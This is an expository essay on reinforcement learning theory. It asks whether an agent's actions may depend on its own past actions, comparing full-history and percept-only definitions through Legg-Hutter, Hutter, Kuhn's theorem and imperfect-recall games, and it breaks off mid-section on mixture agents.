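# Does it matter whether an agent's actions may depend on its own past actions?

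## Two definitions of an agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems that learn from rewards. In its theory, an agent chooses actions, and after each action an environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For example, the agent could be a chess program and the environment its game, or the agent could be a dog and the environment its trainer. Proving theorems about agents in general requires an exact definition of an agent, which amounts to specifying what its choice of action may depend on. The usual definitions let that choice depend on all the agent's past observations and rewards. They differ on whether it may also depend on the agent's own past actions, and most are given without comment on this difference.

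### The loop

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out the loop between agent and environment as groundwork for a measure of machine intelligence. The two take turns sending symbols, and the environment goes first. Actions come from a finite set, for instance {left, right, up, down}. What the environment sends comes in pairs, an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the sample set in the paper has three of them: (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3). Such a pair is a percept. Three turns of the loop produce the string

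o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃

where o stands for an observation, r for a reward and a for an action. Filled in with the sample symbols, one run might go: cold, 0.0, up; warm, 1.0, up; hot, 0.3, down. The agent starts in the cold with no reward, moves up into the warmth, moves up once too often and turns back. The sequence of percepts and actions exchanged so far is the history. At the moment when this agent picks its third action, the history holds three percepts and two actions.

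A deterministic agent always takes the same action for the same input. A stochastic agent assigns a probability to each action and chooses one by a new random draw at every step. Legg and Hutter treat the deterministic agent as a special case of the stochastic one, with probability 1 on a single action.

### What the agent may consult

In Legg and Hutter's definition an agent is a function π that takes the whole history and returns probabilities for the next action. For the third action it gives

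π(a₃ | o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃)

and so on for every later step. (The paper's own example puts the label a₃ on a history that stops at the second percept. By its own ordering the next action there is a₂.) Because a₁ and a₂ stand among the inputs, this is a full-history agent: its next action may depend on all past percepts and on all its own past actions. The reason offered is generality. "We do not want to restrict the agent in any way", Legg and Hutter write, and the restriction they go on to reject is determinism. Own actions get no separate argument. An earlier and shorter version, Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, has the same definition and calls it convenient.

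The 2007 paper does contain an example where past actions matter. The agent can go up or down and observes nothing. In cycle k it receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ if its last action differed from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate. Legg and Hutter comment that this requires the agent to correlate its current action with its previous one, but strictly speaking, an agent can alternate without consulting its past actions by counting percepts and going up on odd turns and down on even turns. The comment fits better for an agent that has to learn from its rewards that alternating earns rewards. Legg and Hutter have such an agent in mind, a simple program that keeps a table of observations, actions and the rewards that followed. It misses the pattern, and they fix this by adding the last two actions, rewards and observations to the table.

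The other definition appears in Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a paper that compares agents by letting environments vote between them. Everything in it is deterministic. An agent is a function A that takes a list of reward-observation pairs and returns an action. An environment is a function e that takes a list of actions and returns a reward and an observation. A run then unfolds like this:

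- e, given the empty list, returns r₁, o₁.
- A(r₁, o₁) returns a₁.
- e(a₁) returns r₂, o₂.
- A(r₁, o₁, r₂, o₂) returns a₂.
- e(a₁, a₂) returns r₃, o₃, and the run continues in this way for ever.

Neither function takes its own earlier outputs as input. Alexander's agent is therefore a percept-only agent, meaning that its next action may depend on past observations and rewards but not on its own past actions. Alexander says that this definition basically agrees with Legg and Hutter's, except that the agent and environment must both be deterministic. Alexander does not mention that past actions are left out, or explain why.

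An agent can be written as a table with one row for each input it might face, and a full-history agent needs a much larger table than a percept-only agent. With the three possible percepts and four possible actions in the sample sets above, a percept-only agent needs 3³ = 27 rows for its third action. A full-history agent needs a row for every combination of three percepts and two earlier actions, which makes 27 × 4² = 432 rows.

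Percepts can also reveal a past action. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which the player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, sees the coins, and earns a dollar for a correct guess. If one coin lands heads and the player gets the dollar, the guess must have been "one". If the player gets no dollar in that case, the guess could have been either "none" or "two". So how much information a percept-only agent lacks about its past actions depends partly on the environment.

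### Hutter's two forms

The percept-only form is older than Legg and Hutter's measure, and Hutter himself used it. It occurs in his papers on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward (no computer can run it exactly). Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, writes x for a percept and y for an action, lets the agent move first, and states the agent's policy as

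p(x₁ … xₖ₋₁) = y₁ … yₖ

The agent is a function that takes percepts as input and outputs the full list of its actions up to the present. The environment does the reverse, taking actions and outputting percepts. The notation represents two Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, joined by two tapes. The agent's machine reads the percept tape, writes on the action tape, and also has a private work tape. It can copy its actions onto the work tape as it goes, because "percept-only" describes the function's input and doesn't limit what the machine stores.

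*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) uses both definitions within a few pages. Hutter first defines an agent whose action depends on the history of inputs and outputs, which makes it a full-history agent. In the formal treatment of the deterministic case, he switches to a policy that takes only percepts. He explains in a footnote that any further dependence on the agent's own actions can be removed by recursive substitution, which means replacing each past action with the rule that produced it. He adds that the same is true of the environment. Of all the passages discussed here, this footnote comes closest to a justification for leaving actions out, and Hutter applies it only to deterministic policies.

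Hutter had practical reasons for keeping two notations. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the long paper that first worked out the theory, he calls the percept-only form more elegant and uses it to rank agents by intelligence and to build a version of AIXI with limited computing time. The step-by-step form, in which the choice of action depends on the whole history, has more indices but suits explicit calculation. Hutter also argues that the two forms agree. He writes out the proof for one small case, the choice made in the second cycle when the agent looks ahead to the third, and says that the general case runs the same way with messier notation. The proof compares two ways of writing a single agent, the one that maximises expected reward in a known environment. It does not cover every agent that either definition admits, and it leaves out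 agents that randomise.

### Later definitions

Later work in the same tradition has tended to include actions in the history. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), which presents a working program modelled on AIXI, defines a history as alternating actions and percepts, and a policy as a function from histories to actions. This policy is deterministic, so determinism alone does not explain why Alexander left actions out. The paper does not defend including actions, but its program shows why they are useful. The program plans by building a tree of possible futures, labels each branching point with a history, and predicts the next percept from that history. The same percepts can indicate different futures after different actions, so a prediction that ignored the actions would often be worse.

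Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, also define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions, where histories consist of action-observation pairs. They say that the definition captures how experience gives rise to behaviour, and they set aside the agent's internal workings. They do not discuss why experience includes actions. They define reward as a function of an action and an observation, and leave open whether the environment sends it or the agent works it out. If the agent works it out, deleting actions from the history can delete the rewards too, because the observation alone may not determine them. The percept-only definition makes sense only where the reward arrives as part of the percept, as it does for Legg and Hutter and for Alexander.

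Abel and colleagues single out the histories that a given agent and a given environment can produce with probability above zero. For comparing definitions of an agent, it is more useful to consider the slightly broader set of reachable histories, which a given agent could produce with probability above zero in some environment. Since any sequence of percepts can come from some environment, a history is reachable exactly when the agent gave each action in it a probability above zero at that point. An agent that always goes up cannot reach a history that contains "down". Legg and Hutter's definition still requires an entry for such histories, specifying what the agent would do after an action it never takes.

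### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter wanted a single number for how well an agent does across many environments. One environment would not be enough, and Alexander proves as much for the deterministic case: whatever an agent earns in a given environment, some other agent earns the same there by reciting the same actions blindly, whatever the percepts are. The score that Legg and Hutter propose is

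Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ over an endless run. This total could be infinite, so the usual approach is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. Legg and Hutter reject this because any fixed factor limits how far ahead the agent has reason to look. With a factor of 0.95 the limit is about 20 cycles, and some tasks require looking further ahead. They instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The alternation example meets this condition because its possible rewards start at 1/8 in the third cycle and halve each cycle after that, adding up to 1/4. The alternating agent collects all of them, so it has V = 1/4. An agent that repeats one action forever has V = 0, and an agent that tosses a fair coin at every step has V = 1/8.

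E is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including environments that behave randomly.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to some fixed reference computer. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment whose description is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They argue that an intelligent agent will favor simple explanations of what it has observed, and that a fair measure should reward this on average.

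No program can compute K in general, so nobody can calculate the score exactly. Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition, not as a test. Alexander objects that the score depends on the choice of reference computer. He also objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, while agents' scores depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less. Legg and Hutter anticipate the first objection with the standard reply that changing the reference computer alters K by at most a constant. But K is an exponent in the weight, so a change of just ten bits can change an environment's weight a thousandfold.

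The formula depends on the agent only through V, which depends on how the agent behaves in each environment. The formula has no term for what the agent consults.

### Three questions

Every percept-only agent is also a full-history agent that ignores its own actions, so full-history agents can do everything percept-only agents can. The question of whether they can do more divides into three.

- **Behaviour.** Given a full-history agent, is there a percept-only agent that produces every history with the same probability in every environment?
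- **Learning.** If an agent does not know which environment it is in, can it still come to do well there without access to its past actions?
- **Scores.** Does removing past actions from an agent's input change which Legg-Hutter scores agents can reach?

If the answer on behaviour is yes, the other two answers are also yes, because agents that behave alike learn alike and receive the same reward. If it is no, the other two questions remain open. Agents can behave differently and still receive the same reward. In the alternation example, an agent that starts with "up" and one that starts with "down" choose different actions in every cycle, yet each receives 1/4. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal learning, because two agents can have the same total over all environments even if one of them fails in some.

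## Deterministic agents can recompute what they did

A deterministic agent gains nothing from access to its past actions. It always gives the same answer to the same input, so it can work out what it did from its past percepts. Every deterministic full-history agent therefore has a percept-only counterpart that acts identically in every environment, so access to past actions makes no difference to learning or scores either. This holds as long as the agent can run its own program exactly and the action it chose is the action that took place.

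### The proof

Take any deterministic full-history agent π, and write x for a percept and a for an action. The following rules build a percept-only agent A from it:

- A(x₁) = π(x₁)
- A(x₁, x₂) = π(x₁, a₁, x₂), where a₁ = A(x₁)
- A(x₁, x₂, x₃) = π(x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, x₃), where a₁ = A(x₁) and a₂ = A(x₁, x₂)

The later rules follow the same pattern. A receives only percepts and fills in the missing actions by computing, step by step, what π would have done.

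A proof by induction shows that A and π act alike in the same environment. The first percept comes before any action, so its probabilities are the same for both agents, and A(x₁) = π(x₁) by construction. Now suppose that both agents produce every history up to the k-th percept with the same probability. In any such history that A produces, the actions are A(x₁), A(x₁, x₂) and so on, which are exactly the actions that A fills in before it applies π. So both agents apply π to the same complete history and choose the same k-th action. The probabilities of the next percept depend only on the history so far, so both agents also produce every history up to percept k + 1 with the same probability.

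The environment may be random, because its random choices reach both agents through the percepts. If a computer can run π, it can also run A.

For example, an agent we can call the reverser starts with "up", repeats its last action as long as the reward does not fall, and switches between "up" and "down" whenever it does. On the percepts from the sample run, (cold, 0.0), (warm, 1.0) and (hot, 0.3), it goes up, up again because the reward rose, and then down because the reward fell. Its rule uses its last action, but its actions can be computed from the percepts alone, because it goes up if the reward has fallen an even number of times so far and down if the reward has fallen an odd number of times.

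Hutter left this recursive substitution to a footnote, and he relies on it elsewhere without comment. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, he writes a policy as a function of percepts alone and then remarks that it may depend on the complete history. Both statements can be true only because a deterministic policy's past actions follow from its percepts.

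Researchers on planning state the point more openly. Their standard model is the POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a task in which the agent receives observations but cannot see the underlying state. In the decentralized version, several agents work together, each relying only on its own observations and actions. In *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) first define a policy as a function of past actions and observations. They then drop the actions because a deterministic agent can infer them from its observations. Their agents don't observe their rewards, so the inference doesn't require a full percept.

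Dropping the actions greatly reduces the number of policies to search. One of their test problems has two agents in front of two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Each agent can open the left door, open the right door or listen, and it hears a sound from the left or from the right. Over three steps, with each agent taking its first action before it hears any sound, there are 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 possible sequences of actions and observations per agent, which allow 3⁴³ policies, or about 3 × 10²⁰. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 sequences of observations, which allow 3⁷ = 2,187 policies.

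The same fact shortens a calculation in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020). The probability of a sequence of observations is normally a sum over every sequence of actions the agent might have taken. With four possible actions at each step and eleven observations, the sum has 4¹⁰ terms, more than a million. Under a deterministic policy, only one sequence of actions fits the observations, so the sum has only one term.

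The argument also works when the observations carry no information. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that in this case a policy that may depend on its previous actions reduces to a function of the time step.

### Counting two-step agents

Counting the agents in a small example shows what happens to the extra full-history ones. The example has two actions, "up" and "down", two percepts, (cold, 0) and (warm, 1), and two steps.

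A full-history agent needs an action for each of the 2 possible first percepts. At the second step, it needs an action for each combination of first percept, first action and second percept, which adds 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories. With 2 possible actions for each of these 10 histories, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 full-history agents. A percept-only agent needs an action for each of the 2 first percepts and 4 pairs of percepts, so there are 2⁶ = 64 percept-only agents.

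Every full-history agent has a percept-only counterpart, so the 1,024 full-history agents can only behave in 64 different ways. The table compares the reverser with its counterpart, which goes down if the reward has just fallen and up otherwise.

| History so far | Reverser | Percept-only counterpart | Reachable for these agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold | up | up | yes |
| warm | up | up | yes |
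| cold, up, cold | up | up | yes |
| cold, up, warm | up | up | yes |
| warm, up, cold | down | down | yes |
| warm, up, warm | up | up | yes |
| cold, down, cold | down | up | no |
| cold, down, warm | down | up | no |
| warm, down, cold | up | down | no |
| warm, down, warm | down | up | no |

The two agents respond differently to four of the ten histories. All four have "down" as their first action, but both agents always start with "up", so these differences cannot appear in any environment.

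Every other agent in this example also has exactly four unreachable histories. Whatever it does first after "cold" rules out two of the eight second-step histories, and whatever it does first after "warm" rules out two more. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to choose actions for the four unreachable histories, so each percept-only agent matches 16 full-history agents, for a total of 64 × 16 = 1,024. Exactly one agent in each group of 16 ignores its own past actions in every history.

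The surplus grows quickly. With a third step, there are 42 histories an agent can face and 2⁴² full-history agents, about 4.4 trillion, but only 2¹⁴ = 16,384 percept-only agents. Each percept-only agent then behaves the same as more than 268 million full-history agents, and the full-history definition adds no new behaviour here.

### Histories that never happen

The count of 1,024 depends on treating two agents as different whenever their answers differ for any history. Legg and Hutter's definition does this because it requires answers even to unreachable histories. So does the definition in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the deterministic agents are all the functions from histories to actions.

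Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, follow Legg and Hutter in requiring agents to have an answer for every history, including unreachable ones, because this simplifies many definitions. If agents needed answers only for reachable histories, each agent would have its own set of inputs, since its answers at the first step determine which histories are reachable at the second. Changing one early answer could then make new histories reachable for which the agent has no answers. When all agents share the same inputs, any answer can change independently of the rest, and Alexander and colleagues use this when they study how small changes to an agent affect its score.

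They also define when two agents differ only in answers that never matter. For an agent π and a history h, let P^π(h) be the product of the probabilities that π gives to the actions in h. This is the probability that π would take those actions if the environment supplied those percepts. For a deterministic agent it is always 1 or 0, and it is 0 exactly when h contains an action that the agent would not have taken. Two agents π and ρ are equivalent, written π ≡ ρ, if

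1. for every history h, P^π(h) = 0 exactly when P^ρ(h) = 0, and
2. for every history h that ends in a percept and has P^π(h) ≠ 0, π and ρ give the same probability to every action.

Two agents are equivalent if they can reach the same histories and respond identically in all of them. The second condition implies the first, since agents that respond identically in every history one of them can reach can reach the same histories. In the two-step case, this relation sorts the 1,024 agents into 64 groups of 16. The proof shows that every deterministic full-history agent is equivalent to one that ignores its own actions.

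Equivalent agents also earn the same expected reward in every environment. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a history is P^π(h) multiplied by a factor that depends only on the environment. Equivalent agents have the same P^π(h) for every history, so in any given environment they produce each history, and each sequence of rewards, with the same probability. Conversely, if two deterministic agents are not equivalent, they act differently after some reachable history, and an environment that replays the percepts of that history will reveal the difference.

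The relation also extends the result to some agents that are not strictly deterministic. Alexander and colleagues point out that an agent may toss a coin in response to histories it cannot reach and still be equivalent to a deterministic agent. Such an agent therefore also has a percept-only counterpart. Treating equivalent agents as the same assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent does. An environment that could run the agent's program on an invented history could distinguish between them.

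### What recomputation costs

The proof compares functions, which a machine has to compute. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the agent function, an abstract mapping from percept sequences to actions, from the agent program that implements it. Two programs can implement the same function but require very different amounts of computation.

The direct way to recompute past actions is to rerun the program π on the whole list of percepts at every step. Choosing the k-th action then takes k runs of π, one for each earlier action and one for the new one. Over a thousand steps that comes to 500,500 runs, while an agent that is given its past actions needs 1,000. If a careless program recomputes each past action from scratch every time the formula uses it, the number of runs doubles with each step, and the twentieth action alone takes 524,288.

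Alexander describes an agent that works by rerunning a team of two deterministic agents. It does whatever both members would do for as long as they agree. When they first disagree, a fixed rule selects one of them based on the percepts so far, and the team acts as that agent from then on. The team's definition doesn't include a record of the selection, so at every step the team goes back through the percepts, finds the first disagreement again and reapplies the rule. If the two members have always agreed, computing the team's hundredth action takes two hundred runs of its members.

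Extra computing time can also change behaviour. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a machine outputs null actions while it is still computing, and the agent function includes them. If the environment keeps running in the meantime, a program that spends ten time steps reconstructing its past implements a different function from one that answers at once. Legg and Hutter's loop avoids this problem because the environment does not proceed until the agent has acted.

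Keeping a running state takes less computation. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) describes such agents with three functions that set the initial state, update it at each step, and choose an action from it. The state could be a list of all actions so far, but it can often be much smaller. The reverser needs only its current direction and the last reward. A full-history agent also has a running state, as *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) makes clear. It updates that state by appending the latest entries to a list, a rule that definitions based on histories usually leave unstated.

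An agent that has neither the full list of percepts nor a suitable running state can no longer recompute its actions. If it keeps only its last ten percepts, for example, its previous action may have depended on an earlier percept that it no longer has. A record of actions then gives even a deterministic agent information it would otherwise lack. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (2021) describes a small task in which the best policy is to alternate between left and right, and the observations reveal nothing about the state. An agent that remembers its last observation and its last action learns to alternate within two time steps and earns the maximum average reward of 1. An agent that used only its last observation could not tell which direction came next.

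Both methods also need an exact copy of the program. For a learning agent, this includes the starting values and the learning rule, because a rerun has to repeat the learning too. Small errors can have lasting effects. If a copy of the reverser wrongly starts with "down", it gets every past action wrong, because each action repeats or reverses the one before. If an engineer edits the program halfway through a run, rerunning the new version gives the actions that version would have taken.

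### When the chosen action is not the executed one

Recomputation recovers the movement the agent chose, which may differ from the one it made. Suppose the percepts carry no information and the environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent's second movement repeats its first. The agent chooses "up", but one time in ten the motor slips on the first move and the agent goes down instead. An agent that has the actual movement in its history can always repeat it and get a reward of 1. A percept-only agent can do no better than go up again, for an average reward of 0.9.

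This is a counterexample to the proof only if the history records the executed movement in place of the chosen one. In Legg and Hutter's definition, an action is a symbol that the agent sends, and anything that happens to the symbol afterwards belongs to the environment. The history then contains "up" even when the motor went down, so the full-history agent also earns 0.9, and the proof holds. If the history records the executed movement instead, the first action is no longer a function of the percepts, and every agent can reach all ten histories in the two-step case. The 1,024 full-history agents then behave in 1,024 different ways. Adding a sensor that reports the movement removes the difference between the two kinds of agent, because both receive its reading as a percept.

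The problem is more serious when a different agent controls the first step. Suppose the reverser takes over after the history "warm, down, cold". The reward has fallen, so the reverser switches from "down" to "up". Its percept-only counterpart receives only "warm, cold", infers that its first action was "up", and switches to "down". The agents' responses to unreachable histories made no difference when each agent ran from the start, but now they determine what happens. The proof does not apply because it assumes that the agent's own program chose every action in the history.

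Hutter's percept-only notation has the same limitation. His formula for a policy's value partway through a run sets every action, from the first cycle onwards, equal to the policy's own output. The formula therefore makes sense only for histories that the policy could have produced, and it gives no value for a policy that takes over from another. Legg and Hutter's function works in that case, provided the new agent receives the record of its predecessor's actions.

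A slipping motor, a predecessor's choice and an agent's own coin toss all cause trouble because they make the action depend on something other than the percepts and the program.

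## Agents that randomise lose something

A deterministic agent can recompute its past actions from its program and percepts, but a stochastic agent can recompute only their probabilities. Suppose the program gave "heads" and "tails" a probability of 1/2 each, and the agent drew "heads". Rerunning the program gives the same probabilities, and a new draw will match the old one only half the time. Unless a later percept reveals the draw, a percept-only agent cannot make its next action depend on it. This can cut the agent's guaranteed reward by half, or by much more.

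### Independent choices

The difference appears in the probability of a sequence of actions. Suppose the environment will send the percepts x₁ and x₂ whatever the agent does. A full-history agent π then takes the actions a₁ and a₂ with probability

π(a₁ | x₁) · π(a₂ | x₁ a₁ x₂)

For a percept-only agent ρ, the probability is

ρ(a₁ | x₁) · ρ(a₂ | x₁ x₂)

Once the percepts are fixed, the percept-only agent's choices are independent, so its probabilities for a₂ do not depend on a₁. The choices are like tosses of separate coins, whose biases can depend on the percepts.

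An agent that cannot condition on its past actions can still make its later choices depend on earlier ones if its percepts reveal what it did. For example, an agent that randomly picks "heads" and then sees "heads" on a screen can pick "heads" again. The agent loses something only when its percepts leave it uncertain which action it drew. This often happens in bandit problems, where a learner's regret depends on matching each reward to the action that produced it.

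### Heads twice or tails twice

In a simple example, an agent chooses "heads" or "tails" twice. Before each choice it receives the same percept, a blank observation with a reward of 0. Environment A then gives a reward of 1 if the agent chose heads both times. Environment B gives a reward of 1 if it chose tails both times. All other rewards are 0, and the agent does not know which environment it is in.

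A full-history agent can toss a fair coin for its first choice and then repeat that choice. It goes heads-heads half the time and tails-tails half the time, so it expects 1/2 in each environment.

A percept-only agent chooses heads with some probability p at the first step and some probability q at the second. Because the choices are independent, it expects pq in A and (1 − p)(1 − q) in B. Multiplying the two gives

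p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)

If x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, so this product is at most 1/16. If both expected rewards were above 1/4, their product would be above 1/16. The lower of the two is therefore at most 1/4.

| Agent | Expected reward in A | Expected reward in B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin once and repeats the result (full-history) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Tosses a fair coin at each step | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
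| Chooses heads with probability 3/4 at each step | 9/16 | 1/16 | 9/256 |
| Always chooses heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By the same reasoning, a percept-only agent that expects u in A can expect at most (1 − √u)² in B, while a full-history agent can expect up to 1 − u. For example, if both expect 1/4 in A, the percept-only agent can expect at most 1/4 in B and the full-history agent up to 3/4.

The gap widens when the agent must repeat itself more times. If A rewards ten heads in a row and B rewards ten tails in a row, the agent that repeats its first toss still has an expected reward of 1/2 in each, while a percept-only agent can guarantee no more than 1/1,024.

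However, the percept-only agent loses nothing if only the average matters. If A and B are equally likely, always choosing heads earns 1/2 on average, and no agent of either kind can do better. The Legg-Hutter score is also an average over environments, so a lower guarantee does not by itself mean a lower top score.

### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists studied the same difference in the 1950s. They represent a game as a tree of moves, called an extensive-form game. Points in the tree that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must act the same way at all of them. In the heads-tails example, the percept-only agent has one information set at the second choice, while the full-history agent has two, one after heads and one after tails.

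A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one action for each information set. A player can randomise over plans in two ways:

- With a **mixed strategy**, the player draws a whole plan at random before the game starts and then follows it.
- With a **behaviour strategy**, the player has a separate set of probabilities for each information set and makes a new draw on reaching it.

The percept-only player has four plans: heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails. A mixed strategy can play heads-heads and tails-tails with probability 1/2 each, which earns 1/2 in both environments. A behaviour strategy for this player is a choice of p and q, so it can guarantee no more than 1/4. Legg and Hutter's stochastic agents correspond to behaviour strategies because they make a new random draw at every step.

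Harold Kuhn showed in a 1953 paper that the two methods are equally powerful for a player with perfect recall. For any mixed strategy such a player uses, some behaviour strategy produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities, however the other players act. *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, quotes Kuhn as saying that the rules allow a player with perfect recall "to remember everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". *Conditional Recall* (2025) defines this formally, using a list for each point in the tree of the information sets the player has passed through and the actions it took there. The player has perfect recall if the list is the same for all points in the same information set.

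Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger divide perfect recall into three independent conditions: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have a clear meaning for each player. A percept-only agent fails only the first. It keeps every percept and can always count them to tell which step it is on.

The usual proof of Kuhn's theorem shows how to build the behaviour strategy. At each information set, the player discards every plan that conflicts with the actions it has taken so far. It then gives each action the share of the remaining probability that belongs to plans choosing it. If the original strategy picks heads-heads or tails-tails with equal probability, the first choice is heads with probability 1/2. After heads, only heads-heads remains, so the player chooses heads again for certain. This is the full-history agent that repeats its toss. A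 percept-only agent cannot do this because, without a record of its past actions, it doesn't know which plans to discard.

Perfect recall is also necessary for the result. Thompson showed this in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* (1952), a RAND memorandum that built on Kuhn's proof before the 1953 paper came out. Without perfect recall, some mixed strategy has no behaviour strategy with the same expected payoffs. The argument has the same structure as the heads-tails example, where the mixed strategy produces heads-heads and tails-tails but never heads-tails. A behaviour strategy that sometimes produces each of the first two must sometimes start with heads and sometimes end with tails. Because its draws are independent, it will sometimes produce heads-tails as well.

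Thompson says behaviour strategies are worth studying partly because a "player" may be a team whose members cannot agree on a common plan beforehand or communicate well enough during play. A percept-only agent resembles a team with a different member acting at each step. Every member receives the full list of percepts, but each tosses its own coin and never learns how the others' coins landed.

### Forgetting only one's own actions

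Players can lose information in several ways, and a percept-only agent's loss is one of the mildest. *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall* (Kaneko and Kline, 1995) identified a condition that covers it, called A-loss recall. A player has A-loss recall if everything it has forgotten can be traced to forgetting its own actions. More precisely, for any two points in the same information set, the sequences of actions the player took to reach them are either the same or first differ at an earlier information set that both paths passed through, where the player took a different action on each path.

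Every percept-only agent meets this condition. Two histories that it cannot tell apart contain the same percepts. If their actions differ, the agent had received the same percepts in both histories when it first acted differently, so it was at the same information set.

Kaneko and Kline proved that mixed strategies make up for the missing memory exactly when the player has A-loss recall. Behaviour strategies never fully make up for it. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994), a dissertation that contains the same result, describes a player with A-loss recall as able to play "as-if" it had perfect recall. Once the player has drawn a plan, its play is deterministic, so it can work out its past actions from the plan. For example, a player that has drawn tails-tails knows at the second step that it began with tails.

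Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, use a game that shows where this stops working. Alice and Bob play as a team, which the analysis treats as one player. Someone rolls a die with three faces, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and then Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. If the number is even, they win by choosing the same side, and if it is odd, by choosing different sides. There are three versions:

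- Neither Alice nor Bob learns anything before choosing. Bob's turn then lacks only Alice's action, so the team has A-loss recall.
- Alice learns whether the die shows 2, and Bob learns nothing. The team has now lost a fact about the die as well as an action, so it does not have A-loss recall.
- Alice learns whether the die shows 2, and Bob sees Alice's choice but not the die. The team remembers its action but has forgotten what it learned, so it does not have A-loss recall either.

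The last version is the reverse of a percept-only agent. If Alice and Bob draw a joint plan in advance, Bob knows what Alice will do in each case, but not what the die showed. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls this kind of forgetting "signal loss". An agent that keeps only its latest percept can suffer from it, and randomising in advance does not recover the earlier percepts.

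In all three versions the team's best chance of winning is 2/3, which it gets by always choosing heads. A shared coin doesn't help because the team knows the odds of the die. John Isbell proved the general result in 1957, and *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) proves it again. If a player facing known odds can always tell whether it has been at a decision point before, some pure strategy does at least as well as any behaviour strategy. Such a player doesn't need to randomise, and a percept-only agent that doesn't randomise loses nothing.

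Known results on computing strategies show the same pattern. For a single player with A-loss recall in a known game, Gimbert and colleagues report an algorithm that finds the best strategy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) explains that this is possible because, against a fixed opponent, it is enough to solve the game as if the player had perfect recall. When such a player wants the best guarantee against an opponent who chooses in response to its strategy, the task becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The heads-tails example is a small case of this, with an opponent who picks environment A or B. The percept-only agent's best guarantee is 1/4, although its best reward in either environment alone is 1.

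### The absent-minded driver

The best-known puzzle about imperfect recall involves a different kind of forgetting. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. Taking the first exit pays 0, taking the second pays 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, which pays 1. The driver cannot tell the two exits apart and does not remember whether he has already passed one.

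The driver has only two pure strategies. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is 1.25 for a fair coin and reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Choosing one of the pure strategies at random in advance does not help, because either one makes him do the same thing at both intersections. Randomising at each step therefore does better here than randomising once at the start, the reverse of the heads-tails example.

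The two cases differ in what the player knows about time. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* describes an absent-minded player as one that forgets even how many actions it has taken. A percept-only agent has received one percept at the first intersection and two at the second, even if the percepts look identical, so it can follow the rule "continue at the first, exit at the second" and collect 4.

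Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that without absent-mindedness, mixed strategies are always at least as powerful as behaviour strategies. A percept-only agent therefore never gains by randomising afresh at each step instead of once at the start.

The driver also faces a planning conflict that a percept-only agent avoids. If he may not randomise, his best plan in the bar is to continue at every intersection. When he reaches one, he may reason that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting would give him an average payoff of 2, and he may want to change the plan. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), judging a strategy from the start and judging it during play give the same answer under A-loss recall, so a strategy that still looks best whenever the player reconsiders the rest of its plan is also the best one from the start.

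### Mixture agents

Kuhn's construction has a close counterpart in the theory of universal agents. Alexander and colleagues wanted to combine several agents into one without side effects, such as one agent's weaknesses making another's worse. They modelled their approach on sortition, the practice of choosing officials by lottery. An agent could draw one member of a group at the start, with fixed probabilities, and act as that member for the whole run. In every environment, its expected reward would be the average of the members' expected rewards, weighted by those probabilities.

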